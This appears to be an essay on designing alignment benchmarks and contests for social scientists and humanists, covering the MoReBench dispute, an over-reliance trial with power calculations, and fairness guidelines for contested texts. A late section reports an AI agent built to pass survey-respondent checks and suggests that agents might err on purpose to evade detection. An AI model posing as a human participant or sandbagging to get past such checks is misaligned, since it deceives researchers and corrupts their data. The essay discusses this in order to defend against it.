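| Score | The total number of comparisons in a model's reply |

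A reply that likens a group to animals twice and to a disease once scores 3. Someone who can't program can still object to the definition. A colleague might notice that it omits common slurs, or a disabled person might point out that it misses calling disabled people "inspirational". A sociologist could question whether three mild comparisons should score higher than one call to treat people like animals.

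Wallach and colleagues contrast this with two popular tests of stereotyping, which went almost straight from a broad definition to a dataset. The online workers who wrote the examples had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may have disagreed with one another.

They also describe several ways to check construct validity. One is to see whether the score differs enough from a measure of general hostility, since a reply can be rude without demeaning a group. Another is to consider how people will use the score. If a company uses it to block text, the filter might stop a disabled person from getting help writing about insults they have received.

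This is a strong argument for using social science in evaluation, but a weaker one for recruiting social scientists. Wallach and colleagues say that researchers can use the framework without consulting social scientists, although they advise consulting them when the stakes are high. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a similar process for organisations considering an AI tool. In its example, a rail company turns a manager's worry that staff will lose important skills into a measure of over-reliance. Holmes and colleagues allow a language model to stand in for the people affected when consulting them is difficult, but note that unwritten knowledge usually has to come from people directly. Machine-learning researchers could use either method to build a benchmark on their own.

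### What a score can support

Two philosophers, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow from the theory of psychological testing to ask what someone can conclude from a benchmark. Given suitable data, a score supports a conclusion about how a model would do on more examples of the same kind. Anything further needs extra assumptions:

score + assumptions → conclusion

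Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence for and against them, and narrowing the conclusion to fit that evidence. A recent dispute over MoReBench shows why this matters. Its organisers concluded that leading models were still weak at moral reasoning. This conclusion assumes that the experts' criteria are a fair standard and that a model that omits a consideration has failed to recognise it.

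Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute both assumptions. Menghang Zhu works in a school of philosophy and Seth Lazar in a school of government. They gave models the same task as the philosophers, which was to write criteria for a dilemma. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models included 84–89% of what the human criteria covered, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68–72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria must be general enough. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

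The rewriting result is a serious problem for MoReBench, because it suggests that some low scores came from the wording of the criteria. The list results are less persuasive, because listing considerations seems to be easy even for weak models and doesn't require weighing one against another. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the human criteria, only eight points less than Claude Opus 4.6, although the scores for their ordinary answers differed by more than 16 points. Zhu and Lazar accept that the two tasks test different abilities.

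They also report that the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the humans' lists. But GPT-5.4 helped judge which considerations were unique, and it may have favoured its own way of writing, since its lists had by far the highest ratio, at 4.44.

Even a sound score may leave out something important. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders examined 16 alignment benchmarks. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by making its uncertainties clear. A psychologist who knew how to stop people trusting a chatbot too much could not have raised a model's score on any of them by making its answers easier to check.

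### Objections to scoring meaning

Some humanists would object to rating texts with numbers at all. BridgeAlign had people rate the quality of documents from 1 to 5, with criteria that include thematic depth. A literary scholar might reply that a text has depth because of how its parts work together for a particular reader, and that a score of 4 records none of this. Two readers could also give the same text a 4 for incompatible reasons.

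The objection applies to narrower criteria too. A criterion might, for example, reward a reply to the worried parent for mentioning the teenager's trust. A model could meet it with a token sentence about trust while using a tone that encourages the parent to pry. A good reader would notice the contradiction, but a grader following the checklist might still award the mark.

Chatelain and colleagues, who favour benchmarks, share some of these concerns. They warn that too much standardisation could suppress the context, uncertainty and disagreement that give the social sciences much of their value. They also worry that social scientists might start choosing questions that are easy to score. According to Koch and Peterson, something similar had already happened in machine learning, which became a monoculture.

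These are good reasons to keep the text and the readers' explanations alongside any score, and to leave some questions unscored, but they don't rule out all scoring. Critics of the field use numbers too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* uses a close reading of 94 papers and a rubric for grading their philosophical positions to challenge how AI researchers think about value. The grades show the pattern across the papers, and readers can check any grade they doubt against the paper itself.

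### Have these disciplines only labelled and advised?

Social scientists and humanists seldom took part as solvers in the eight efforts. Only Democratic Inputs had them among its entrants, and their teams proposed ways of consulting the public instead of competing for a score.

This is partly because social scientists and humanists had no way to enter most of the other efforts. In the speech and protein contests, a new team could build a program and submit it. Most alignment benchmarks test finished language models, which usually come from large companies. A historian with a good idea about how a chatbot should handle disagreement can enter only if the organisers accept instructions, arguments or proposals.

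Scholars from these disciplines supplied answers or criteria in three of the eight efforts: Humanity's Last Exam, MoReBench and BenCSSmark. In all three they also decided some of what the benchmark would measure, so they had more power than ImageNet's labellers.

The clearest exceptions to the expected pattern are recent. Social scientists chose the concepts in BenCSSmark, and Zhu and Lazar redesigned another team's test and challenged its main result. In September 2025, 70 people attended a workshop on how people and AI systems work together, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) draws on the workshop's discussions to argue that alignment researchers should change what they measure.

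Chen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who relies on an AI assistant, becomes cautious after it makes mistakes, and later relaxes again. Most alignment methods use a person's preference between two replies at one moment. Drawing on research about trust and teamwork, Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should assess the whole sequence of interactions, since a reply that pleases the programmer now could make them too trusting later. In this case social scientists influenced the research question, but through a workshop rather than a benchmark.

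There is little evidence about whether contributors keep working on the problem. Most of the papers describe a single round of work and don't track the contributors afterwards. Nobody seems to have reported how many of MoReBench's 53 experts went on to do other work on AI. Lazar is one of the few philosophers who have visibly returned to the problem. He worked with Daniel Kilov and others on a similar test of models' moral competence in 2025.

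## Designing an alignment benchmark for social scientists and humanists

Few of the experts who contributed to earlier alignment benchmarks seem to have returned to the problem, and nobody seems to have run an alignment contest designed to keep them involved. The procedure and the two designs below are therefore proposals. Most of their parts have precedents in earlier contests, but no organiser has tried them together.

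### Deciding whether to hold a contest

Contests are expensive, and little of the money reaches the entrants. A 2020 contest on running electricity networks had 300 participants and cost about €390,000, according to Richard and colleagues. Scientific expertise and design took €170,000, engineering €120,000 and data €70,000, which left €30,000 for prizes, travel and a conference. The same money would pay for 13 joint projects at €30,000 each, so organisers should consider the alternatives before choosing a contest.

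| What the organisers need | Best first step | Earlier evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A question that interests both fields | A workshop | A 2025 workshop led to a proposal for assessing whole interactions with an AI system instead of single replies |
| Long fieldwork or close reading by people they can already name | A grant | Interviews helped to investigate the errors in the Fragile Families Challenge, but could not have won it |
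| An answer for one particular system | A joint project with its engineers | Netflix never put the winning entry into service |
| Many answers to one agreed question | A contest | On InnoCentive, the variety of solvers' interests best predicted success |

Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) also warn in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* that not every question suits a contest. They suggest dropping a question that looks impossible after a trial run.

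An open call may not reach outsiders either. In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy held an essay contest to find ideas that might change its views on AI risk. It drew 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Schukraft wanted the contest to work against groupthink, but had earlier predicted on a forum that most entries would probably come from people who shared the basic worldview of the funder's staff. Organisers who want anthropologists to take part should invite some by name, as Axelrod did with game theorists.

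### From the question to the results

Once the organisers have settled on a contest, six steps remain.

1. **Name the discipline and a question it already asks.** "Psychologists" is better than "social scientists", and "Why do people follow bad advice?" is better than "How can we align AI?" Ask five members of the discipline whether they could publish an answer in their own journals. The Netflix Prize had room only for psychology that helped to predict ratings.
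2. **Choose the role and the form of entry.** Ask for something the discipline already produces, and have the organisers do the programming, which deterred many teams in the lensing contest GREAT3. Members of the discipline should also help to write the task, as sociologists did for the Fragile Families Challenge.
3. **Pilot it.** Stolovitzky and colleagues recommend a dry run to check that the data can answer the question and that no trivial method solves it. Expect to change something, as DARPA did in its early speech contests.
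4. **Score it.** Fix the main measure before the contest opens, publish others beside it, and offer a judged prize for criticism of the test. In the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 66% of respondents tended to tune their systems to the metric rather than to real use.
5. **Publish everything.** In the same survey, 70% tended to report positive results rather than negative ones. Low-ranked teams could stay anonymous and write shorter papers, so that they have less reason to withdraw. Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, also describe an adjudication phase, in which entrants can raise problems with the evaluation.
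6. **Run it again or close it.** Raise the money for two rounds at the start, because many speech newcomers left the language conferences when their contests ended. Write down beforehand what would make a third round pointless.

### For social scientists: a trial of ways to reduce over-reliance

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept wrong advice from it. Psychologists would recognise this as their kind of problem, because they have spent decades studying how people use advice. Over-reliance also matters for alignment, because much of the harm from a badly aligned chatbot depends on people believing it.

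In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with chatbots that argued for right or wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted an always-wrong chatbot only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they trusted it 48% of the time, and they trusted an always-right chatbot no more often.

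Feedback therefore helps, but people often can't get it. The worried parent, for example, isn't told whether the advice is correct. Contestants would investigate what else protects people from bad advice.

Each team would submit a small change to a chat session, a page on the theory behind the change, and a prediction of which users it will help most. The change could not reveal the right answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests changes such as stating the model's limits, requiring an extra click at important decisions, and removing typing indicators that make a chatbot seem human. A sociologist might instead show users how other people had disagreed about the advice.

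**Procedure.** Participants would answer 30 questions, discuss six of them with a chatbot and then answer those six again, much as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Those researchers had first tried their questions on 90 students, who got 47% right. Questions this hard would give most people both right and wrong answers to discuss. For each participant, software would pick:

- two questions they got right, on which the chatbot argues for the wrong answer
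- two they got wrong, on which it argues for the right answer
- two on which it agrees with them, so that disagreement is not a clue

**Score.** Measuring over-reliance alone would let a useless entry win. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 13 measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, the rejection of good advice. They also describe two newer measures for cases where the person and the AI system initially disagree: how often people keep a right answer despite wrong advice, and how often they correct a wrong answer after right advice. The contest should average the two, as some invented results show.

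| Change to the chat | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| A warning never to trust chatbots | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| A prompt to check the chatbot's reasoning | 65% | 60% | 62.5% |

The warning greatly reduces over-reliance, but only by making people ignore good advice as well. The average gives it no credit for that.

A questionnaire about trust would be easier to run but could mislead. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot without making it less persuasive. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet their donations were similar whether they had advice from an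 AI system, a person or nobody.

The organisers should also ask whether people would want to keep the change. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, the interventions that most reduced over-reliance often frustrated users. An intervention that works on reasoning questions also may not work on other tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three methods used to make them think harder reduced bias from AI recommendations.

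### How many people the trial needs

To compare one entry with a control group, each group needs about

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

people. Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. *z*₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm that the organisers will accept, and *z*₂ on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For a 5% risk and 80% power, the values are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting 0.1 standard deviations then takes

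2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people per group

The same formula gives about 700 per group for an effect of 0.15, which is the number that the warning-label study recruited.

Ten entries give ten chances of a false alarm. Testing each at the 0.5% level keeps the overall risk at or below 5%, but raises *z*₁ to 2.81:

2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 2,660 people per group

Ten entries and one control group therefore need 11 × 2,660, or about 29,000 people. Some participants will drop out or fail the checks. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) recruited 2,361 people for one study and 1,555 for another, but analysed only 1,992 and 1,216. With similar losses, the organisers would have to recruit 35,000 to 37,000 people.

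The warning-label study paid participants $12 an hour. If a session lasted 45 minutes, each person who finished would cost $9, before the recruitment company's fees.

| Design | People who finish | Payments | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven equal groups | 29,260 | $263,000 | Cost |
| Larger control group | 23,070 | $208,000 | Less precise comparisons between entries |
| Two stages | 13,380 | $120,000 | May drop a good entry early |
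| Eleven equal groups, looking for 0.2 standard deviations | 7,320 | $66,000 | Likely to miss smaller effects |

A larger control group saves money because the organisers compare every entry with it. With ten entries, the most efficient control group is √10 (about 3.2) times the size of each entry's group. That means 5,540 people in the control group and 1,753 for each entry.

In the two-stage design, the first stage tests each entry on 500 people. It only ranks the entries, so it needs no control group. The best three then enter a second trial with new participants and a control group, which takes about 2,094 people per group. Suppose that one entry has a true effect of 0.1 and the other nine have no effect. The effective entry would reach the second stage about 94% of the time, so its overall chance of success would fall from 80% to about 75%. That reduction seems reasonable given that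 the design cuts the number of participants by more than half.

It is less clear whether 0.1 is the right target. If people get about half of the four scored answers right, and those answers vary independently, the standard deviation of their scores is 25 percentage points. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is then 2.5 points, or one more right answer in every 40. An organiser who thinks this is too small to matter could save a lot of money by aiming to detect an effect of 0.2 instead.

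But real effects can be even smaller than 0.1 standard deviations. The closest precedent is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which teams designed new ways of ordering social media posts. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the plan was to have about 1,500 people per group, to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, then tested five algorithms on 9,386 people during and after the 2024 US election campaign. On average the algorithms reduced political hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, and the best two by 0.042 and 0.044. A simple comparison would need about 8,100 people per group to detect an effect of 0.044 reliably. Stray and colleagues also measured people's attitudes beforehand, which helps reduce the noise.

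Changes to a chatbot may work better than changes to a news feed, because the person is making a decision while using the chatbot. In the light-touch study, short warnings cut AI political persuasion by about 46%. Before the organisers commit to a target, a pilot with a few hundred people would show how much scores vary, and so how many percentage points 0.1 standard deviations represents.

### Choosing which interventions to test

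The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge required a working prototype with each entry. They received 21 entries and chose eight finalists, who then had a month to make their software ready for use. The organisers could afford to test only five algorithms. In the end, three came from the contest, and the organisers chose the other two themselves. Organisers of an over-reliance contest should announce beforehand how many places are open to entrants and accept a script or a sketch instead of software.

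The Prosocial Ranking Challenge removed names from entries and required judges with a conflict of interest to step aside. The second rule mattered because one listed judge was also on a finalist team. An over-reliance contest could follow CASP's simpler rule and bar judges from entering.

Judges could choose eight of the ten entries and fill the last two places by lottery from the remaining eligible ones. The lottery would help protect unusual theories, a safeguard the Strengthening Democracy Challenge lacked. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge offered winning teams authorship of the paper and let entrants propose up to three survey questions. An over-reliance contest could do the same, so that a psychologist whose entry fails still has data on their theory.

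A later follow-up would show whether the effects last, but it is expensive. Stray and colleagues got 16,823 responses to their first survey and only 3,739 to their last. Following up only the best three entries would limit the cost.

### For humanists: guidelines for judging fairness to a contested text

Some readers take Machiavelli's *The Prince* as sincere advice to rulers, and others as a satire on them. If a chatbot gives a student only the first reading, a scholar might call the answer unfair even though it contains no factual mistake. Another might reply that few specialists now accept the satirical reading, so a short answer can leave it out. Historians, literary scholars and scholars of religion often argue about such questions.

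Six teams would each write guidelines for judging whether a model represents a contested text or tradition fairly. As in SANTA, they would choose their own theory and write no software. Each team would receive a $5,000 grant at the start instead of competing for a prize.

The organisers would then collect 100 passages in which several models explain texts and traditions that the teams had not seen in advance. Two outside readers would apply each guideline to all 100 passages, marking each one fair, unfair or undecided and giving a reason in a sentence or two:

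6 guidelines × 2 readers × 100 passages = 1,200 readings

At ten minutes each, that is 200 hours of work. Paying readers $40 an hour would cost $8,000, far less than any version of the trial above.

One careless reader could ruin a guideline's results. To reduce that risk, each of the 12 readers could apply one guideline to 50 passages and another to the other 50. Four people would then use each guideline, and the total would still be 1,200 readings. The readers would need similar training, as SANTA's organisers concluded.

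**Judging.** Five judges who are not on any team would assess the guidelines, and at least two of them should be specialists in the texts and traditions concerned. They would apply SANTA's three criteria and also judge whether a scholar with a rival view would accept the guideline's description of that view.

Agreement between readers should help find unclear instructions but not decide the ranking. If two readers agree on 80 of 100 passages, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points. With chance agreement at 58%, as in the earlier example, kappa could be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.71. Many differences between six guidelines would fall within that range.

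The organisers could also write ten of the 100 passages themselves and put an obvious distortion, such as an invented quotation, in five of them. If readers using a guideline pass most of those five, the guideline has failed a basic check. MoReBench's philosophers tested their criteria similarly, with deliberately good and poor answers.

After judging the passages, readers would check one another's reasons, as in the VariErr dataset. The organisers would correct any mistakes the readers admit, and would publish both judgements where two readers disagree but accept each other's reasons. A model's result might then be 55 passages that both readers found fair, 20 that both found unfair and 25 on which they disagreed. Nobody should count those 25 as errors, and scholars may find them the most interesting part.

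**Publication.** As in SANTA, a humanities journal would publish each guideline as a signed article with a signed review. The journal would agree to this before the contest opens. The organisers would also release the passages, judgements and reasons, and invite every team to write an essay on the passages readers disagreed about.

SANTA's planned second contest was long delayed, so a smaller follow-up would be safer. Within a year, the organisers could apply the best guideline to new answers from the same models and publish what changed.

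### Setting the tests of recruitment in advance

Organisers should write down a threshold for each part of recruitment before registration opens, because those who choose their measures after the contest can usually find one that makes it look successful. The numbers here are only suggestions.

| Test | Evidence | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Each person's field, recorded at registration | Twice as many newcomers from the discipline as in the previous year |
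| Change | Decisions about the task or score that the organisers changed because of an entrant's argument | At least two, published with the reasons |
| Staying | A talk, paper, course or project on the problem in the third year, in any venue | At least 25% of newcomers |

Suppose that 14 of 40 newcomers are still working on the problem after three years. The rate is 35%, and its approximate 95% interval is

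0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.35 ± 0.15

or 20% to 50%. The result is above the threshold, but the interval includes rates well below it. Reducing the margin to ten points either way would take about 87 newcomers, which is more than most specialist contests attract. With only 40, the organisers should also describe what the 14 are doing and whether they still use their own discipline's methods.

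Following up with people who registered but never entered would give a rough comparison. They were probably less interested than entrants from the start, so a difference between the groups would not prove that the contest caused it.

### When AI systems write the entries or the answers

A language model could probably write a plausible guideline or intervention, since leading models could list most of the considerations in MoReBench's criteria. A ban on AI help would be hard to enforce, and some entrants may have good uses for it. The organisers could instead require entrants to disclose AI use, allow one entry per person, and discuss each finalist entry live with the team behind it.

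The organisers should also have a model write an entry and submit it under a code, so that the judges can't tell which entry is the model's. If it finishes in the top half, either the judges can't recognise what the scholars contribute or the scholars are contributing little that a model can't. In either case, the organisers should not run the same task again.

AI-written survey answers mainly threaten the trial. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of the standard checks on survey respondents. This shows that AI can get past the checks, but not how often it does so in real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that such warnings are overstated, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study whose answer to that question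 was "not yet". Both the reply and the study had authors with ties to Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, though an outside researcher called the study rigorous.

Fraud by people may be a bigger problem than bots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research that traced apparent bots to people abroad who were filling in surveys for money.

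Fully automated participants may be rare, but many real participants seem to use AI for some of their answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on one large platform had used AI for open-ended answers. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) found AI-generated answers in two surveys run through Prolific.

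If a share *f* of the trial's "participants" are AI agents unaffected by any intervention, a true effect of 0.1 will be measured as 0.1 × (1 − *f*). With 10% agents, the measured effect is 0.09, and the trial needs 23% more people to detect it. With 20%, it is 0.08, and the trial needs 56% more. Pausing the trial when the estimated share reaches 10% would keep the loss manageable.

The design offers one way to make that estimate. People found the questions by Jones and colleagues so hard that someone who gets nearly all 30 right before receiving any advice has probably had help. An AI agent could make mistakes on purpose, so the organisers should also test a few hundred people in supervised rooms and compare their answers with those of online participants. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* found that patterns across a person's whole set of answers can also reveal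 AI use.

### Leaks, saturation and publicity

Jones and colleagues published their full list of questions, which helps others repeat the experiments but also lets participants and AI developers find them. A contest would therefore need new questions each round, and the second design would need new passages. Entrants can also work out the answers to a hidden test by guessing repeatedly, so Stolovitzky and colleagues advise limiting submissions and banning teams that register under several names.

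A benchmark can also become too easy within a round or two. Alignment organisers could move to harder cases in stages, as CASP's organisers did. The trial could include an extra group that does receive feedback, to show roughly how much improvement is possible. Once the best entry does as well as that group, another round on similar questions would add little.

Developers could misuse either score. As the warning-label result suggests, a company could add a label, report that users had become more wary of its chatbot, and leave out that the chatbot was just as persuasive as before. A narrow name for the score, such as "Resistance to wrong advice on 30 reasoning questions", would help because it is hard to advertise as "trustworthy AI". Organisers should also disclose any money from developers, as Stray and colleagues did when Google's Jigsaw unit helped to fund two of the algorithms they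 tested.

The thresholds in this table are proposals too, and a pilot might show that some should be stricter.

| Hazard | Remedy | When to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entries by AI agents | Disclosure, one entry per person, live discussion, a hidden entry written by a model | The model's entry finishes in the top half: retire the task |
| AI-written survey answers | Hard questions before any advice, checks across all of a person's answers, a supervised comparison group | Estimated share of agents passes 10%: pause recruitment |
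| Test leakage | New material each round, with a few old items for comparison | Scores on old items are over five points higher than on new items of equal difficulty: drop the old items and rescore |
| Rapid saturation | Harder cases in stages | The best entry matches the feedback group, or readers find 95% of passages fair, and the discipline sees no harder question worth asking: close the contest |
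| Use of scores for publicity | A narrow name, and terms that require companies to quote all measures with the model's version and date | A developer does not correct a misleading claim within 30 days: withdraw its result. A second developer does the same: end the public ranking |

The organisers will have reasons to keep the contest going, including their own papers and the next grant. A small panel that neither enters the contest nor earns money from it should decide when a stopping rule applies. At least one member should come from the discipline the contest is trying to recruit.
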